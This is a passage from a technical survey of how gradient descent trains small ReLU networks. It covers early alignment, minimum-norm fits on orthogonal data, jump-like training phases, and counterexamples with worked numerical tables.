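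The gap shrinks as d grows, but the relative error doesn't vanish, because the solution shrinks too. The shortest w₊ is close to Σ y_i x_i/d over the positive examples, and its length is proportional to √(n₊/d). If the classes are equally large, all labels are ±1 and the step size is 1/(2d), the final w₊ makes an angle of about 27° with the shortest one, however large d is.

The same calculation shows that the gap comes mainly from the size of the first step. Even with exactly orthogonal examples, a step of order 1/d overshoots the boundary w₊·x_j = 0 and leaves a negative coefficient. With infinitely small steps, the neuron would stop at the boundary and this coefficient would vanish. That fits the result for gradient flow on orthogonal data, where small initialization leads to the minimum-norm interpolator. The theorem does not cover infinitely small steps because it sets a lower limit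 on the step size.

### What the high-dimensional theorem needs

Lai and colleagues simulated training in settings their assumptions don't cover, always with ten examples. With d = 2,000 and every example active at the start, two neurons behaved as the theorem predicts. With d = 15 and the same kind of start, the examples did not divide cleanly into active and frozen, and they influenced one another throughout training.

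Their simulation with d = 50 trained a single positive neuron from tiny random weights with a very small step. The neuron always ended at the smallest-norm weights that linearly fit some subset of the examples, with negative labels replaced by zero. The starting weights, though tiny, determined which subset, and the neuron didn't fit all the positive examples.

The requirement that every example start active is strong. With ten examples, only about one random start in a thousand has every example active on the neuron of its own sign. An example that starts inactive on that neuron stays inactive, as on orthogonal data. In a simulation with d = 2,000, two neurons with random starting weights failed to reach zero loss for this reason.

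Adding neurons makes success more likely but the analysis harder. When Lai and colleagues trained four neurons, two of each sign, some became inactive on examples they should have stayed active on. Their extension to more than two neurons avoids this by choosing the initialization so that each example activates exactly one neuron of its own sign. Neurons of the opposite sign may also start active on it, but they become inactive after the first step. Each neuron then fits a separate set of examples.

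For this extension they prove only an upper bound, of order √(mn/d) for m neurons, on the distance between gradient descent's solution and the shortest fit. The proof bounds this distance by the sum of the two solutions' lengths, so it doesn't show whether they point the same way. On orthogonal examples, they point in different directions. With the output weights fixed, the two positive neurons in the shortest fit share every positive example equally, and the two negative neurons do the same with the negative examples. If the two neurons of each sign fit disjoint sets of examples, the sum of squared weights is twice that of the shortest fit.

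### The three points with fixed output signs

For the same network of one positive and one negative neuron, the answer can be found exactly, without any condition on the dimension, for three points in the plane: x1 = (1, 0) and x2 = (2, 2) with label +1, and x3 = (−1, −1) with label −1.

All zero-loss solutions are easy to find. No neuron is active on both x2 and x3. The positive neuron must be active on x2, so only w₋ can fit x3, which requires w₋·x3 = 1. This leaves w₊ to fit x2 alone. The label of x1 then leaves one free number p:

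w₊ = (1 + max(p, 0), −1/2 − max(p, 0)) and w₋ = (p, −1 − p)

| p | w₊ | w₋ | Sum of squares | Does w₋ separate the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, −1/2) | (−1, 0) | 2.25 | yes |
| −1/2 | (1, −1/2) | (−1/2, −1/2) | 1.75 | yes |
| 0 | (1, −1/2) | (0, −1) | 2.25 | yes |
| 1 | (2, −3/2) | (1, −2) | 11.25 | no |

The positive neuron separates the labels for every p, but the negative neuron does so only for p ≤ 0, because for positive p it is also active on x1 and cancels part of the positive neuron's output there.

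Training from a small start leads to p close to −1/2, the shortest of these solutions, provided that neither neuron dies. If w₋ starts active on x3 alone, it moves only along (−1, −1), so the difference between its two entries never changes, and p ends at −1/2 plus half that difference. For a start of length λ, this is within λ/√2 of −1/2. If w₋ starts active on x1 or x2, these points push it away while its length is still of order λ, so they also change p only by order λ. Training from a large start can end elsewhere. For example, w₋ = (−1, 0) already fits x3, so it never moves and p = −1.

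The positive neuron has more turning to do. If it starts near zero and active on x1 and x2, it is the linear model from the first section, and we can solve its motion exactly. With the loss averaged over the three points, it goes through these stages:

| Time | Output on x1 | Output on x2 | Angle of w₊ |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | 33.7° |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 27.7° |
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.09 | 20.6° |
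| 3 | 0.57 | 1.11 | −1.4° |
| 10 | 0.86 | 1.04 | −21.5° |
| limit | 1 | 1 | −26.6° |

The neuron fits x2 quickly because x2 is long, and it overshoots the label. The output on x1 then approaches 1 slowly, because the neuron must raise it without raising the output on x2. It does this by turning 60 degrees while the loss is already falling. At about time 2.8 it passes (1, 0), the direction it would converge to under the logistic loss, and it ends along (2, −1).

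Under exact gradient flow, some starts don't reach zero loss because a neuron stops on the dead ray at 135°, as in early alignment. If both starting directions are uniformly random, about 54 percent of starts with very small weights avoid this and do reach it.

If training also changes the output weights, one live neuron of each sign and a small balanced start lead to the same two directions. The resulting network has the smallest sum of squared weights among all networks that fit the three points, whatever their width. To see why, consider

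F(u) = (3/√5) max(0, u·x1) − (1/(2√5)) max(0, u·x2) − (1/√2) max(0, u·x3)

F(u) lies between −1 and 1 on each of the four arcs of the circle, and so for every unit vector u. For any network that fits the data, multiplying F(u_j) by a_j|w_j| and summing over the neurons gives 3/√5 − 1/(2√5) + 1/√2 = 1.825. The sum of |a_j||w_j| is therefore at least 1.825. The sum of squared weights is at least twice that, or 3.65, and the trained network attains this bound.

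### Two neurons and Gaussian inputs

Researchers can also follow two neurons exactly when the inputs are Gaussian, because averages over the inputs then have simple formulas. The easiest target for two neurons of opposite sign is a linear one, v·x, which they can reproduce by pointing along v and −v, since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent on a finite sample finds such a fit when training the hidden and output weights together.

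In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) train two neurons of the same sign, max(0, w_1·x) + max(0, w_2·x), to match a target of the same form with unit vectors v_1 and v_2 at most 90° apart. They use gradient flow on the loss averaged over all Gaussian inputs rather than over a finite dataset.

When the initial weights are small, both neurons first turn towards the bisector of v_1 and v_2. This is early alignment again, except that G is now an average over Gaussian inputs instead of a sum over examples. Li and colleagues prove that the bisector maximizes this G as long as the angle between v_1 and v_2 is at most about 127.5°. Beyond that angle, the bisector isn't a local maximum.

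The two neurons then grow along the bisector until their combined length is close to

(2/π) ((π − α/2) cos(α/2) + sin(α/2))

where α is the angle between v_1 and v_2. For α = 90° this is 1.51. The loss has then dropped from 0.66 to 0.09 and nearly stops falling, although both neurons are still 45° away from the directions they need. This point is a saddle, so a small difference between the neurons grows, and they separate until one points along v_1 and the other along v_2. Two neurons that start with exactly the same weights never separate, because they always receive the same gradient.

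Li and colleagues also list every point where the gradient vanishes and both neurons are nonzero. All of these points are saddles except the exact solution, which training reaches from typical small initializations. Simulations by Lai and colleagues show that two neurons trained on a finite dataset can instead stop at a positive loss. A Gaussian distribution includes inputs in every direction, so no nonzero neuron can be inactive on all of them.

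### Two points and the exponential loss

With the exponential loss, the weights grow forever and the influence of the start fades. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, measure how fast it fades in a minimal example. The inputs are the numbers 1, with label +1, and −1, with label −1. The network has one positive and one negative neuron with biases and fixed output weights:

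h(x) = max(0, w_1 x + b_1) − max(0, w_2 x + b_2)

Appending a constant 1 to each input turns the data into x₊ = (1, 1) and x₋ = (−1, 1), which are perpendicular. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that once the average loss falls below 1/2, gradient flow can make (w_1, b_1, w_2, b_2) converge in direction only to (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, 1/2). In that limit, the positive neuron points along x₊ and the negative neuron along x₋.

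This follows from the KKT conditions, which the limit must satisfy. Under these conditions the positive neuron equals λ₊x₊, minus a multiple of x₋ if the neuron is active on x₋ or exactly at its boundary. But x₊ and x₋ are perpendicular, so subtracting a multiple of x₋ would make the neuron's inner product with x₋ negative, and the neuron would be inactive on x₋. The positive neuron must therefore be a multiple of x₊, and the same argument applies to the negative neuron. In the limit, the network's output between the two points is a multiple of x and changes sign at 0, as far as possible from both points.

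Gradient descent reaches the same limit, but slowly. Once each neuron is active only on its own point, w_1 and b_1 increase by equal amounts, so w_1 − b_1 never changes. For the negative neuron, w_2 + b_2 never changes. The outputs on the two points grow like the logarithm of the number of steps t. The network changes sign at

x* = (b_2 − b_1)/(w_1 − w_2)

The numerator tends to half the sum of the two constants, while the denominator grows like ln t. Unless the constants cancel, x* approaches 0 at the rate 1/ln t. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove this rate for almost every starting point with loss below 1/2 and any fixed step size up to 0.5.

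For example, let w_1 = 2.8, w_2 = −0.2 and both biases start at 0. The boundary x* is then already at its ideal position, but the negative neuron has a smaller output on its point and learns faster at first, which moves the boundary. If we multiply the number of steps by the step size to get a training time, the boundary and the neurons move as follows:

| Training time | Boundary x* | Angle between the positive neuron and x₊ |
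|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45° |
| 30 | 0.21 | 36° |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 22° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 11° |

The component of the positive neuron's weight vector perpendicular to x₊ keeps its initial value. With the squared loss, it would remain a fixed fraction of the final weights. Here that fraction shrinks, but only because the weight vector grows logarithmically.

Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with a step size of 0.05, zero biases and starting weights drawn from a normal distribution with variance 2, a standard choice for ReLU networks. The loss fell below 1/2 within 10,000 steps in 2,368 of them. In about a tenth of those runs, the numerator of x* tended to a value of 1 or more, in which case the boundary takes more than 10^44 steps to come within 0.01 of its ideal position.

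The other runs failed because they started with the wrong signs. With zero biases, the positive neuron is active on x₊ only if w_1 > 0, and the negative neuron is active on x₋ only if w_2 < 0. Both conditions hold together with probability 1/4. If a neuron starts out active on the wrong point, gradient descent pushes it until it is no longer active there, and it dies.

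## Many neurons on orthogonal data

With only one or two neurons, training often fails because a neuron starts on the wrong side of an example. A wide network starts with neurons in many directions, and the question is which of them end up fitting the data. For the squared loss, the most complete answers assume orthogonal inputs, meaning that x_i·x_k = 0 for any two examples. This is a special case, since a d-dimensional space contains at most d such inputs, but it lets researchers follow every neuron from the start of training to zero loss. Taking all inputs to have length 1 shortens the formulas without changing the results.

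### Why orthogonal inputs are easier

Training moves w_j along a weighted sum of the examples on which neuron j is active. The inner product of that sum with x_k has only one nonzero term when the inputs are orthogonal:

d(w_j·x_k)/dt = a_j (y_k − h(x_k))/n if neuron j is active on x_k, and 0 otherwise

A neuron's response to x_k therefore changes only because of the error on x_k. The other examples affect it only through the output weight a_j, which all examples share.

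The set of examples that activate a neuron can therefore only shrink. When the initial weights are small, a neuron with a positive output weight becomes inactive on the negative examples. Its inner product with each of them falls to zero, and it stays there because the ReLU's derivative at zero is zero. The time this takes doesn't depend on the starting scale λ, so for small λ it happens long before the loss changes noticeably.

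From then on, the positive-output neurons respond only to positive examples and the negative-output neurons only to negative ones, so the network has split into two smaller networks that share no examples.

The starting pattern also determines the direction each neuron turns to during early alignment. A positive-output neuron turns to the sum of y_k x_k over the positive examples on which it started active. With p positive examples there are 2^p − 1 such sums. Only the sum over all p is a separating direction, and a neuron pointing along any other sum is active on only part of the class.

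### Four phases of training

Boursier and colleagues analysed the case in which some neurons, here called covering neurons, start active on every example whose label has the same sign as the neuron's output weight. They assume at least one covering neuron for each sign of the output weight, a balanced Gaussian initialization of scale λ, no zero labels, and different sums of squared labels for the two classes.

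Let D₊ be (1/n) Σ y_k x_k over the positive examples and D₋ the same sum over the negative ones, and suppose that |D₊| is the larger. For small enough λ, training has four phases:

1. The covering neurons turn to D₊ and −D₋. After a time ε log(1/λ)/|D₋|, where ε is a small constant, their cosines with these directions are at least 1 − 2λ^ε, and all weights are still tiny.
2. The positive covering neurons grow and fit all the positive labels at about t = log(1/λ)/|D₊|. The network then stays near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes although the negative labels are still unfitted.
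3. The negative covering neurons reach order one at about t = log(1/λ)/|D₋| and fit the negative labels.
4. The remaining error decays exponentially, at a rate of at least |D₋|.

The neurons don't turn in the second phase because all the errors shrink in proportion. A group of neurons along D₊ has an output on x_k proportional to D₊·x_k, which is proportional to y_k. At any moment the network has therefore fitted the same fraction of every positive label, and the gradient still points along D₊. If u is the sum of the squared lengths of these neurons, then

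du/dt = 2|D₊| u (1 − u/(n|D₊|))

so u grows exponentially and levels off at n|D₊|. On the three points in the plane, by contrast, the positive-output neurons had to turn by 60 degrees while the loss was falling.

The analysis of the fourth phase uses the standard Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, |∇L|² ≥ cL. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate |∇L|², so wherever the inequality holds, the loss decays at least as fast as exp(−ct). It can't hold along the whole path, because near a saddle the gradient is almost zero while the loss is not. Boursier and colleagues prove it only in a small ball around the final network, with c = |D₋|, and show that training enters the ball and stays there.

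### Why the limit has the smallest norm

As λ goes to zero, the trained network approaches a function that two neurons could compute, one along D₊ and the other along −D₋. This function is the minimum-norm interpolator, as we can show with a short argument like the one for the three points in the plane.

Let Y₊ be the square root of the sum of the squared positive labels, and Y₋ the same for the negative labels. For a unit vector u, define

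F(u) = (1/Y₊) Σ y_k max(0, u·x_k) − (1/Y₋) Σ |y_k| max(0, u·x_k)

where the first sum runs over the positive examples and the second over the negative ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so F lies between −1 and 1. For any network that fits the data, multiplying F(u_j) by a_j|w_j| and summing over the neurons gives Y₊ + Y₋. Half the sum of squared weights is at least Σ |a_j||w_j|, which is therefore at least Y₊ + Y₋. The two-neuron network attains this value.

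Every nonzero neuron of a minimum-norm fit points along D₊ or −D₋, because a network attains the minimum only if F equals 1 or −1 at each of these neurons, and this happens only in those two directions. Every such fit therefore has a neuron active on the whole positive class and another active on the whole negative class.

Boursier and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two inputs on a line, −0.5 with label −1 and 2 with label 1. Appending a constant 1 turns these into the orthogonal vectors (−0.5, 1) and (2, 1). They trained 60 neurons from an initialization of scale 10^−6/√60. The loss left its first plateau after about 5,000 steps and its second after about 11,000. The ratio of these times, about 2.2, is close to the ratio of 2 between |D₊| and |D₋|.

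The learned function has a kink at each of these two data points, with slope 0.8 between them and 0.4 outside them. This contradicts an earlier conjecture that training finds a linear function when one fits the data, since a straight line fits both points. Half the sum of squared weights is 1.34 for the learned function and 2 for the straight line, which needs two opposite neurons.

### Three orthogonal points

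Let the inputs be e1 = (1, 0, 0), e2 = (0, 1, 0) and e3 = (0, 0, 1), with labels 3, 4 and −2. Then D₊ = (3, 4, 0)/3 has length 5/3 and −D₋ = (0, 0, 2)/3 has length 2/3. If both signs have a covering neuron, the network fits the positive labels at time (3/5) log(1/λ) and the negative label at time (3/2) log(1/λ). For λ = 10^−6, these times are about 8.3 and 20.7.

A random neuron has a positive output weight and is active on both e1 and e2 with probability 1/8. In a network of 20 neurons, about 7 percent of starts contain no such neuron. The network then needs one neuron for e1 and another for e2, which grow at the rates 1 and 4/3:

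| Positive covering neuron at the start? | Times of the drops in the loss | Final directions, in order | Loss after each drop | Half the sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.6, 1.5 | (3, 4, 0)/5, e3 | 0.67, 0 | 7 |
| no | 0.75, 1, 1.5 | e2, e1, e3 | 2.17, 0.67, 0 | 9 |

Both networks fit all three labels, but they differ on new inputs that align with only part of the positive class. On (1, −1, 0), the first returns 0 and the second returns 3. The second network reaches zero loss without any neuron that separates the positive class from the negative one, because each of its positive-output neurons is active on only one of the two positive points.

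### How wide the network must be

A neuron covers p positive examples with probability 2^−(p+1), so with equally large classes the network needs a width of order 2^(n/2) to contain such a neuron. Fitting the data takes far fewer neurons. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) proved in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* that a width of about 4 log(n/ε) is enough for gradient flow to reach zero loss with probability at least 1 − ε. Their theorem allows starting weights of any size, as long as each output weight is at least as large in absolute value as the length of its neuron's input weight vector.

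The proof only requires that, for each example, at least one neuron starts active on it and has an output weight with the same sign as its label. Suppose the label y_k is positive. A positive-output neuron's inner product with x_k can fall only while h(x_k) is above y_k, which requires at least one positive-output neuron to be active on x_k. The last such neuron can't switch off, because its inner product with x_k starts to rise again once h(x_k) drops below y_k. The loss keeps falling as long as every example keeps an active neuron.

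On orthogonal data this starting condition is also necessary. If no neuron of the right sign starts active on an example, none ever becomes active on it. A random neuron is suitable for a given example with probability 1/4, so the chance that some example has no suitable neuron is at most n(3/4)^m. The two requirements on the width diverge quickly:

| Examples, half of each label | Neurons that give a 99% chance of fitting them | Neurons that give a 99% chance of a covering neuron for each class |
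|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | about 340 |
| 20 | 27 | about 10,800 |
| 40 | 29 | about 11 million |
| 100 | 33 | about 10^16 |

Between the two widths, training fits the data but misses the minimum norm. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, showed that gradient flow reaches the minimum norm with probability at most m·2^(−n*), where n* is the size of the larger class. For 100 examples and a million neurons, this is less than one in a billion. As shown above, a minimum-norm fit has, for each class, a neuron active on all of its examples, and on orthogonal data such a neuron must have been active on all of them from the start. The proof follows from these two facts and does not depend on the starting scale.

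The theorem also covers weight decay, which adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights to the loss. On orthogonal data, weight decay shrinks a negative inner product w_j·x_k towards zero but never makes it positive, so neuron j remains inactive on x_k. For any penalty below a limit set by the data, gradient flow still misses the global minimum of the penalised loss with the same high probability.

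The same obstacle appears in the loss alone, without considering training. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues divide the set of all weights into regions within which every neuron keeps its activation pattern and output sign. For any dataset, once the width exceeds about 2^n (or n^d, if that is smaller) by a logarithmic factor, almost all regions contain a global minimum of the penalised loss and no worse local minimum. On orthogonal data with a much smaller width, almost no region contains a global minimum. In their simulations, nearly all the regions without a global minimum had a worse local minimum. With Gaussian inputs and labels from a small teacher network, only around a tenth of the regions had a worse local minimum, although few had a global minimum until the width reached the number of possible activation patterns.

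### Training as a series of jumps

Those results leave open which fit a moderately wide network reaches. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026), by James Town and colleagues, settles this question in the limit of small starting weights. The loss stays on a plateau until one neuron grows to order one and fits all the remaining examples on its list, and then a new plateau begins. Boursier and colleagues had already proved this for a single intermediate plateau.

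The description uses the time τ = t/log(1/λ) and writes each neuron's length as λ^q. Every neuron starts at q = 1, and q = 0 means that it has reached order one. During a plateau, an aligned neuron grows like exp(|D_j|t), so its q falls at the constant speed |D_j|. The whole course of training then follows from a short calculation:

1. For each neuron, list the examples on which it starts active and whose label has the sign of its output weight. Set q_j = 1.
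2. Compute D_j = (1/n) Σ y_k x_k over the examples on the neuron's list that the network hasn't fitted yet. A positive-output neuron points along D_j and a negative-output neuron along −D_j.
3. For each neuron that is still small, compute the waiting time q_j/|D_j|. The neuron with the shortest waiting time jumps next.
4. Lower q_j for every other small neuron by |D_j| times that waiting time.
5. Give the jumping neuron its final length and output weight, with |w_j|² = a_j² = n|D_j|. It now fits all the remaining examples on its list, so remove them from every other list.
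6. Go back to step 2 unless all the lists of the small neurons are empty.

For the labels 3, 4 and −2, suppose neuron A starts active on e1 and e2, neuron B on e2 alone, and the negative-output neuron C on e3. Their speeds are 5/3, 4/3 and 2/3. A jumps at τ = 0.6, when q has fallen to 0.2 for B and to 0.6 for C. This jump fits the examples at e1 and e2, so B stops growing at length λ^0.2 because its only example is already fitted. C continues at speed 2/3 and jumps at τ = 1.5.

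With λ = 10^−6, B's final length is about 0.06, so it adds only about 0.004 to the output of 4 on e2. The limit is less accurate when a class has many examples. If ten positive examples have equal labels, a neuron active on nine of them grows almost as fast as a covering neuron, and its q is still only 0.05 when the covering neuron jumps. For λ = 10^−6, its length at that point is about 0.5, so the two neurons grow almost together. This helps explain why the theorem of Boursier and colleagues requires λ to shrink exponentially with the number of examples.

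A neuron keeps its growth from one plateau to the next. Suppose the label of e3 is +2 instead, A is active on e1 and e2, and B is active on e2 and e3, both with positive output weights. A's speed is 1.67 and B's is 1.49. When A jumps at τ = 0.6, B's q has fallen to 0.11. A has now fitted e2, so B's speed drops to 0.67, but B has so little left to grow that it jumps at τ = 0.76. A neuron active on e3 alone would have jumped at τ = 1.5. At the end of training, half the sum of squared weights is 5 for A plus 2 for B, or 7, while the minimum for zero loss is √29 ≈ 5.39.

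Town and colleagues prove that as λ goes to zero, the weights converge to this process, uniformly over any closed time interval that contains no jump. The theorem needs a balanced start and four further conditions:

- Every example is on some neuron's list.
- Every neuron has at least one example on its list.
- No two neurons have the same list.
- No two neurons tie for the next jump. For fixed lists, ties occur only for an exceptional set of labels with measure zero.

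For 100 examples, 50 with each label, and 40 neurons, the first three conditions all hold with probability above 99.8 percent. In much wider networks, some neurons share a list. Town and colleagues believe that the theorem extends to this case, because these neurons grow in the same direction and act as a single neuron.

The hard part of the proof is controlling a growing neuron that is still active on examples other neurons have fitted. Its growth disturbs those fits, and Town and colleagues have to show that the disturbance stays small and that the neuron stays aligned with its remaining examples.

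In their simulation, six neurons with a starting scale of e^−500 fitted 64 orthonormal points with positive labels. To avoid numerical problems, they stored the weights rescaled to near 1 and tracked the logarithm of the scale separately. The first drop in the loss came after about 507,000 steps, and all the drops came at the times the calculation predicts.

The process resembles the greedy procedure of Maennel and colleagues, except that a new neuron can come only from an activation pattern present at the start.

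### How far the result is from the minimum norm

Each jump increases half the sum of squared weights by n|D_j|, the square root of the sum of the squared labels that the neuron fits in that jump. Fitting 16 labels of size 1 with one neuron therefore adds 4, while fitting them with 16 separate neurons adds 16.

A random neuron is active on about half the examples of its class, so a typical jump fits about half of the remaining examples. If n₊ positive examples all have label 1, the successive costs are √(n₊/2), √(n₊/4) and so on, which add up to at most 2.41√n₊. The minimum is √n₊, so the total remains of the same order even though training may use about log n neurons per class instead of one.

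Town and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Half the sum of squared weights at the end of the jump process is at most

5 (√n₊ + √n₋) max |y_k|

with a probability that tends to 1 as the smaller class grows. The logarithm of the width must grow more slowly than n̄^(1/8)/log n̄, where n̄ is the size of the smaller class. If the labels are all of similar size, the result is within a constant factor of the minimum. If one label is much larger than the rest, the bound can be far above the minimum, because it treats every label as if it were the largest.

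Even for a network of width about log n, the explicit probability bound in the proof is positive only when there are more than about 10^48 examples, so the evidence for ordinary datasets comes from simulations. When Town and colleagues increased the number of examples and let the width grow like log n, the squared norm of the trained network and the minimum squared norm both grew like √n.

The proof bounds the norm for every possible order of the jumps, so it can't use the fact that the fastest neurons, which tend to have the most examples, jump first. For instance, with 100 positive examples of equal label and 500 positive-output neurons, the first jump fits about 65 examples instead of 50. This suggests that the norm falls as the width grows, and in a simulation with 32 examples it did approach the minimum. But with PyTorch's default starting weights, the norm kept increasing with the width.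 Nobody has yet proved how the norm depends on the width between log n and 2^n.

### How fast the loss falls at the end

The fitted neurons also determine the speed of the final convergence. The error on an example decays at a rate of at least 1/n times the sum of a_j² over the neurons active on it. At the start, in the setting of Dana and colleagues, this sum is of order one, so the rate is of order 1/n. After a neuron has fitted s examples with labels of order one, its a_j² is of order √s, so the rate rises to order √s/n. If a single neuron fits a fixed fraction of the examples, the rate is of order 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, the rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, up to constants.

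Dana and colleagues prove that the final rate lies between these two orders when the number of neurons is fixed. They obtain every power in between by giving each neuron its own group of examples and varying the group sizes. They conjecture that random initialization leads to 1/√n, which is consistent with their results from 500 networks trained on 1,000 to 2,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions.

### Inputs that are only nearly orthogonal

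Gradient descent can still reach zero loss when the inputs are slightly correlated. For n inputs of length 1 with labels of equal size, Dana and colleagues require the matrix of inner products between different inputs to have an operator norm (its largest stretching factor) below 1/√n. Random inputs in d dimensions satisfy this with high probability when d is at least a constant times n². So in 100 dimensions, the theorem covers about 10 random examples, up to a constant factor. In their experiments with 100 dimensions, networks whose width grew like log n almost always reached zero loss with up to 2,900 examples and almost never with 3,100 or more. The number of examples at which training began to fail grew in proportion to d, so the theorem's condition on the dimension is probably much stricter than necessary.

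The minimum-norm result is more fragile. Boursier and colleagues say their proof extends to inputs whose inner products are of order λ. Random unit vectors in d dimensions have inner products of about 1/√d, so λ = 10^−6 would require about 10^12 dimensions. With larger correlations, neurons can turn while they grow, so alignment and growth are no longer separate. For two neurons and finite steps, Lai and colleagues showed that training on nearly orthogonal data ends near the shortest fit but not at it.

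Correlations between inputs may also help a network reach a short fit. When Boursier and colleagues trained a network on 75 random points in 150 dimensions, the result was close to a two-neuron network. This would be practically impossible on exactly orthogonal inputs, where a neuron covers 37 examples with probability 2^−38. In 150 dimensions the inner products are around 0.08, probably enough for neurons to become active on examples they missed at the start. Boursier and colleagues expect the preference for the minimum norm to hold beyond orthogonal data, apart from some degenerate cases, but they suspect that it is specific to the ReLU and fails for the leaky ReLU.

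## Correlated data in few dimensions, and when zero loss is missed

When the inputs are orthogonal, the error on one example doesn't change a neuron's inner product with the other inputs, so a modest number of neurons can fit any labels. When there are more points than dimensions, each update to a neuron changes its inner product with many inputs, and early alignment can leave all the neurons pointing in one or two directions. Training then reaches zero loss only if neurons near those directions can fit the labels.

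### Labels from a single neuron

*Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, 2023) studies a setting where one direction is enough to reach zero loss. A "teacher" neuron v* of length 1 gives each input x the label max(0, v*·x). The inputs span the space and all lie less than 45° from v*, so every label is positive and any two inputs have a positive inner product. The network is trained by gradient flow on the squared loss, starting from small, balanced weights.

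Because the labels and the inner products between inputs are positive, early alignment turns every live positive-output neuron to the direction of Σ y_k x_k. If such a neuron starts active on a single point, it becomes active on the others one by one. A negative-output neuron becomes inactive on one point after another and dies.

The direction of Σ y_k x_k usually differs from v*, so the live neurons have to turn again while they grow. Let v be the sum of a_j w_j over these neurons, u its direction, and C the matrix (1/n) Σ x_k x_kᵀ. As long as the neurons stay bundled together,

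dv/dt ≈ |v| (D + (u·D)u), with D = C(v* − v)

The hardest part of the proof is to show that the bundled neurons stay close in direction. Chistikov and colleagues write v in terms of the eigenvectors of C. Its coordinates reach their targets in order, from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and all but the last overshoot. They construct a region around this path that v can't leave. Every vector in the region has a positive inner product with every input, so all neurons stay active on all inputs, and the angles between the neurons don't grow. The network then trains almost like one linear neuron, and the loss falls to zero exponentially.

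This works at any width m, even m = 1, provided that at least one neuron with a positive output weight starts active on some data point. With random starting weights, the initial conditions hold with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m. For a fixed starting scale λ, the neurons generally still point in slightly different directions after training. As λ goes to zero, the trained network converges to one in which every nonzero neuron points along v*.

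With ten points and ten neurons, the theorem requires λ below about 10^−1092, even if every data-dependent constant takes its most favourable value. The experiments used λ between about 10^−8 and 16, with 200 neurons, ordinary gradient descent and up to 1,024 dimensions. Many inputs lay slightly more than 45° from the teacher, which the theorem does not cover. The largest angle between active neurons at the end of training still shrank as λ did.

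### Lowest rank against lowest norm

On orthogonal data, as the initial weights shrink toward zero, the trained network approaches one with the fewest possible directions for each sign and the smallest sum of squared weights. Chistikov and colleagues show that for the correlated data they study, the limit always has a single direction, so the matrix of hidden weights has rank one, but a network with two directions can fit the same labels with a smaller sum of squared weights.

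For d points in d dimensions, let χ_k be the vector with χ_k·x_k = 1 and a zero inner product with the other points. Divide the points into two groups, and let p and q be non-negative combinations of the χ vectors of the first and second group, respectively. Replace the neuron v* by v* − εp for a small ε, and add a second neuron ε(p − cq) with c ≥ 0. On the first group, the second neuron's output exactly makes up for the decrease in the first neuron's output. On the second group, the first neuron's output is unchanged and the second neuron outputs zero.

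The change shortens the first neuron by about ε|p| cos∠(p, v*). With the best c, the second neuron has length ε|p| sin∠(p, q) when p and q are at an acute angle. So the pair is cheaper than v* alone if

cos∠(p, q) > sin∠(p, v*)

for some choice of p and q. The theorem adds the converse: if the opposite strict inequality holds for every choice, the one-direction networks are exactly the minimum-norm interpolators. Orthogonal points fall into this second case because their χ vectors are orthogonal too. So do two points in the plane at an acute angle, because their χ vectors form an obtuse angle.

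Three dimensions are enough for a counterexample. Let v* = (0, 0, 1) and take three inputs that lie between 38° and 42° from it, so that all the labels are 5:

| Input | Label | Output of w = (20, 0, 25)/41 | Output of w ≈ (−0.031, 0.152, 0.025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 5) | 5 | 4.51 | 0.49 |
| (4, 0, 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| (4, −2, 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Both neurons have output weight 1 in this table. After balancing, half the sum of squared weights is 0.94 for the pair and 1 for the teacher neuron. Gradient flow from vanishingly small initial weights still converges to the teacher neuron. The bundle forms along (11, 1, 15) and turns 36° as it grows, without splitting in two.

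The inequality still holds after small changes to the points, so such datasets are not rare coincidences. This counts against Boursier and colleagues' expectation that the preference for the minimum norm extends beyond orthogonal data. But the theorem doesn't establish a general preference for low rank, because it covers only labels that one neuron can produce. Chistikov and colleagues leave open what happens when inputs lie between 45° and 90° from the teacher, where a bundle may split and its neurons may switch on and off at different times during training. They also leave open the case of teachers with several neurons, though they expect a simple extension to two teacher neurons on orthogonally separable data.

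### Three points that no width can fit

When fitting the labels requires neurons in two directions, the same alignment can prevent training from reaching zero loss. Boursier and Flammarion proved this with an example in the same paper as their alignment theorem. The example has three inputs on a line, near −1, 0 and 1, each with an appended 1 for the bias. The outer labels are close to 1 and the middle label is close to 0. Each number may vary within a range, up to about 1/6, so the result doesn't depend on exact values.

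For instance, take the inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. Two neurons fit them exactly:

h(x) = max(0, 0.1 − x) + max(0, 10x/9)

With the appended 1, the three inputs have positive inner products with one another, so the only extremal direction is Σ y_k x_k, which is (0, 2.1). A neuron pointing that way returns the same value at every input. The positive-output neurons start in all directions, and 27 percent of them are initially dead. The others turn to (0, 1), become active on all three points, and grow together until their combined output is 0.7, the mean label. This constant output is also the least-squares line, and its loss is 0.09.

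At this point, the errors are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A neuron active on all three points has D = 0, so the bundle stops. For a neuron in any direction u, let f(x) = max(0, u·(x, 1)) be its response. Then

u·D = 0.1 (f(−0.9) − 2f(0) + f(0.9))

This is never negative, because f is convex and its value in the middle is at most the average of its values at the two ends. Negative-output neurons therefore never grow. A positive-output neuron would grow if its kink lay between the points, but every live one has already turned away from the directions that would put its kink there.

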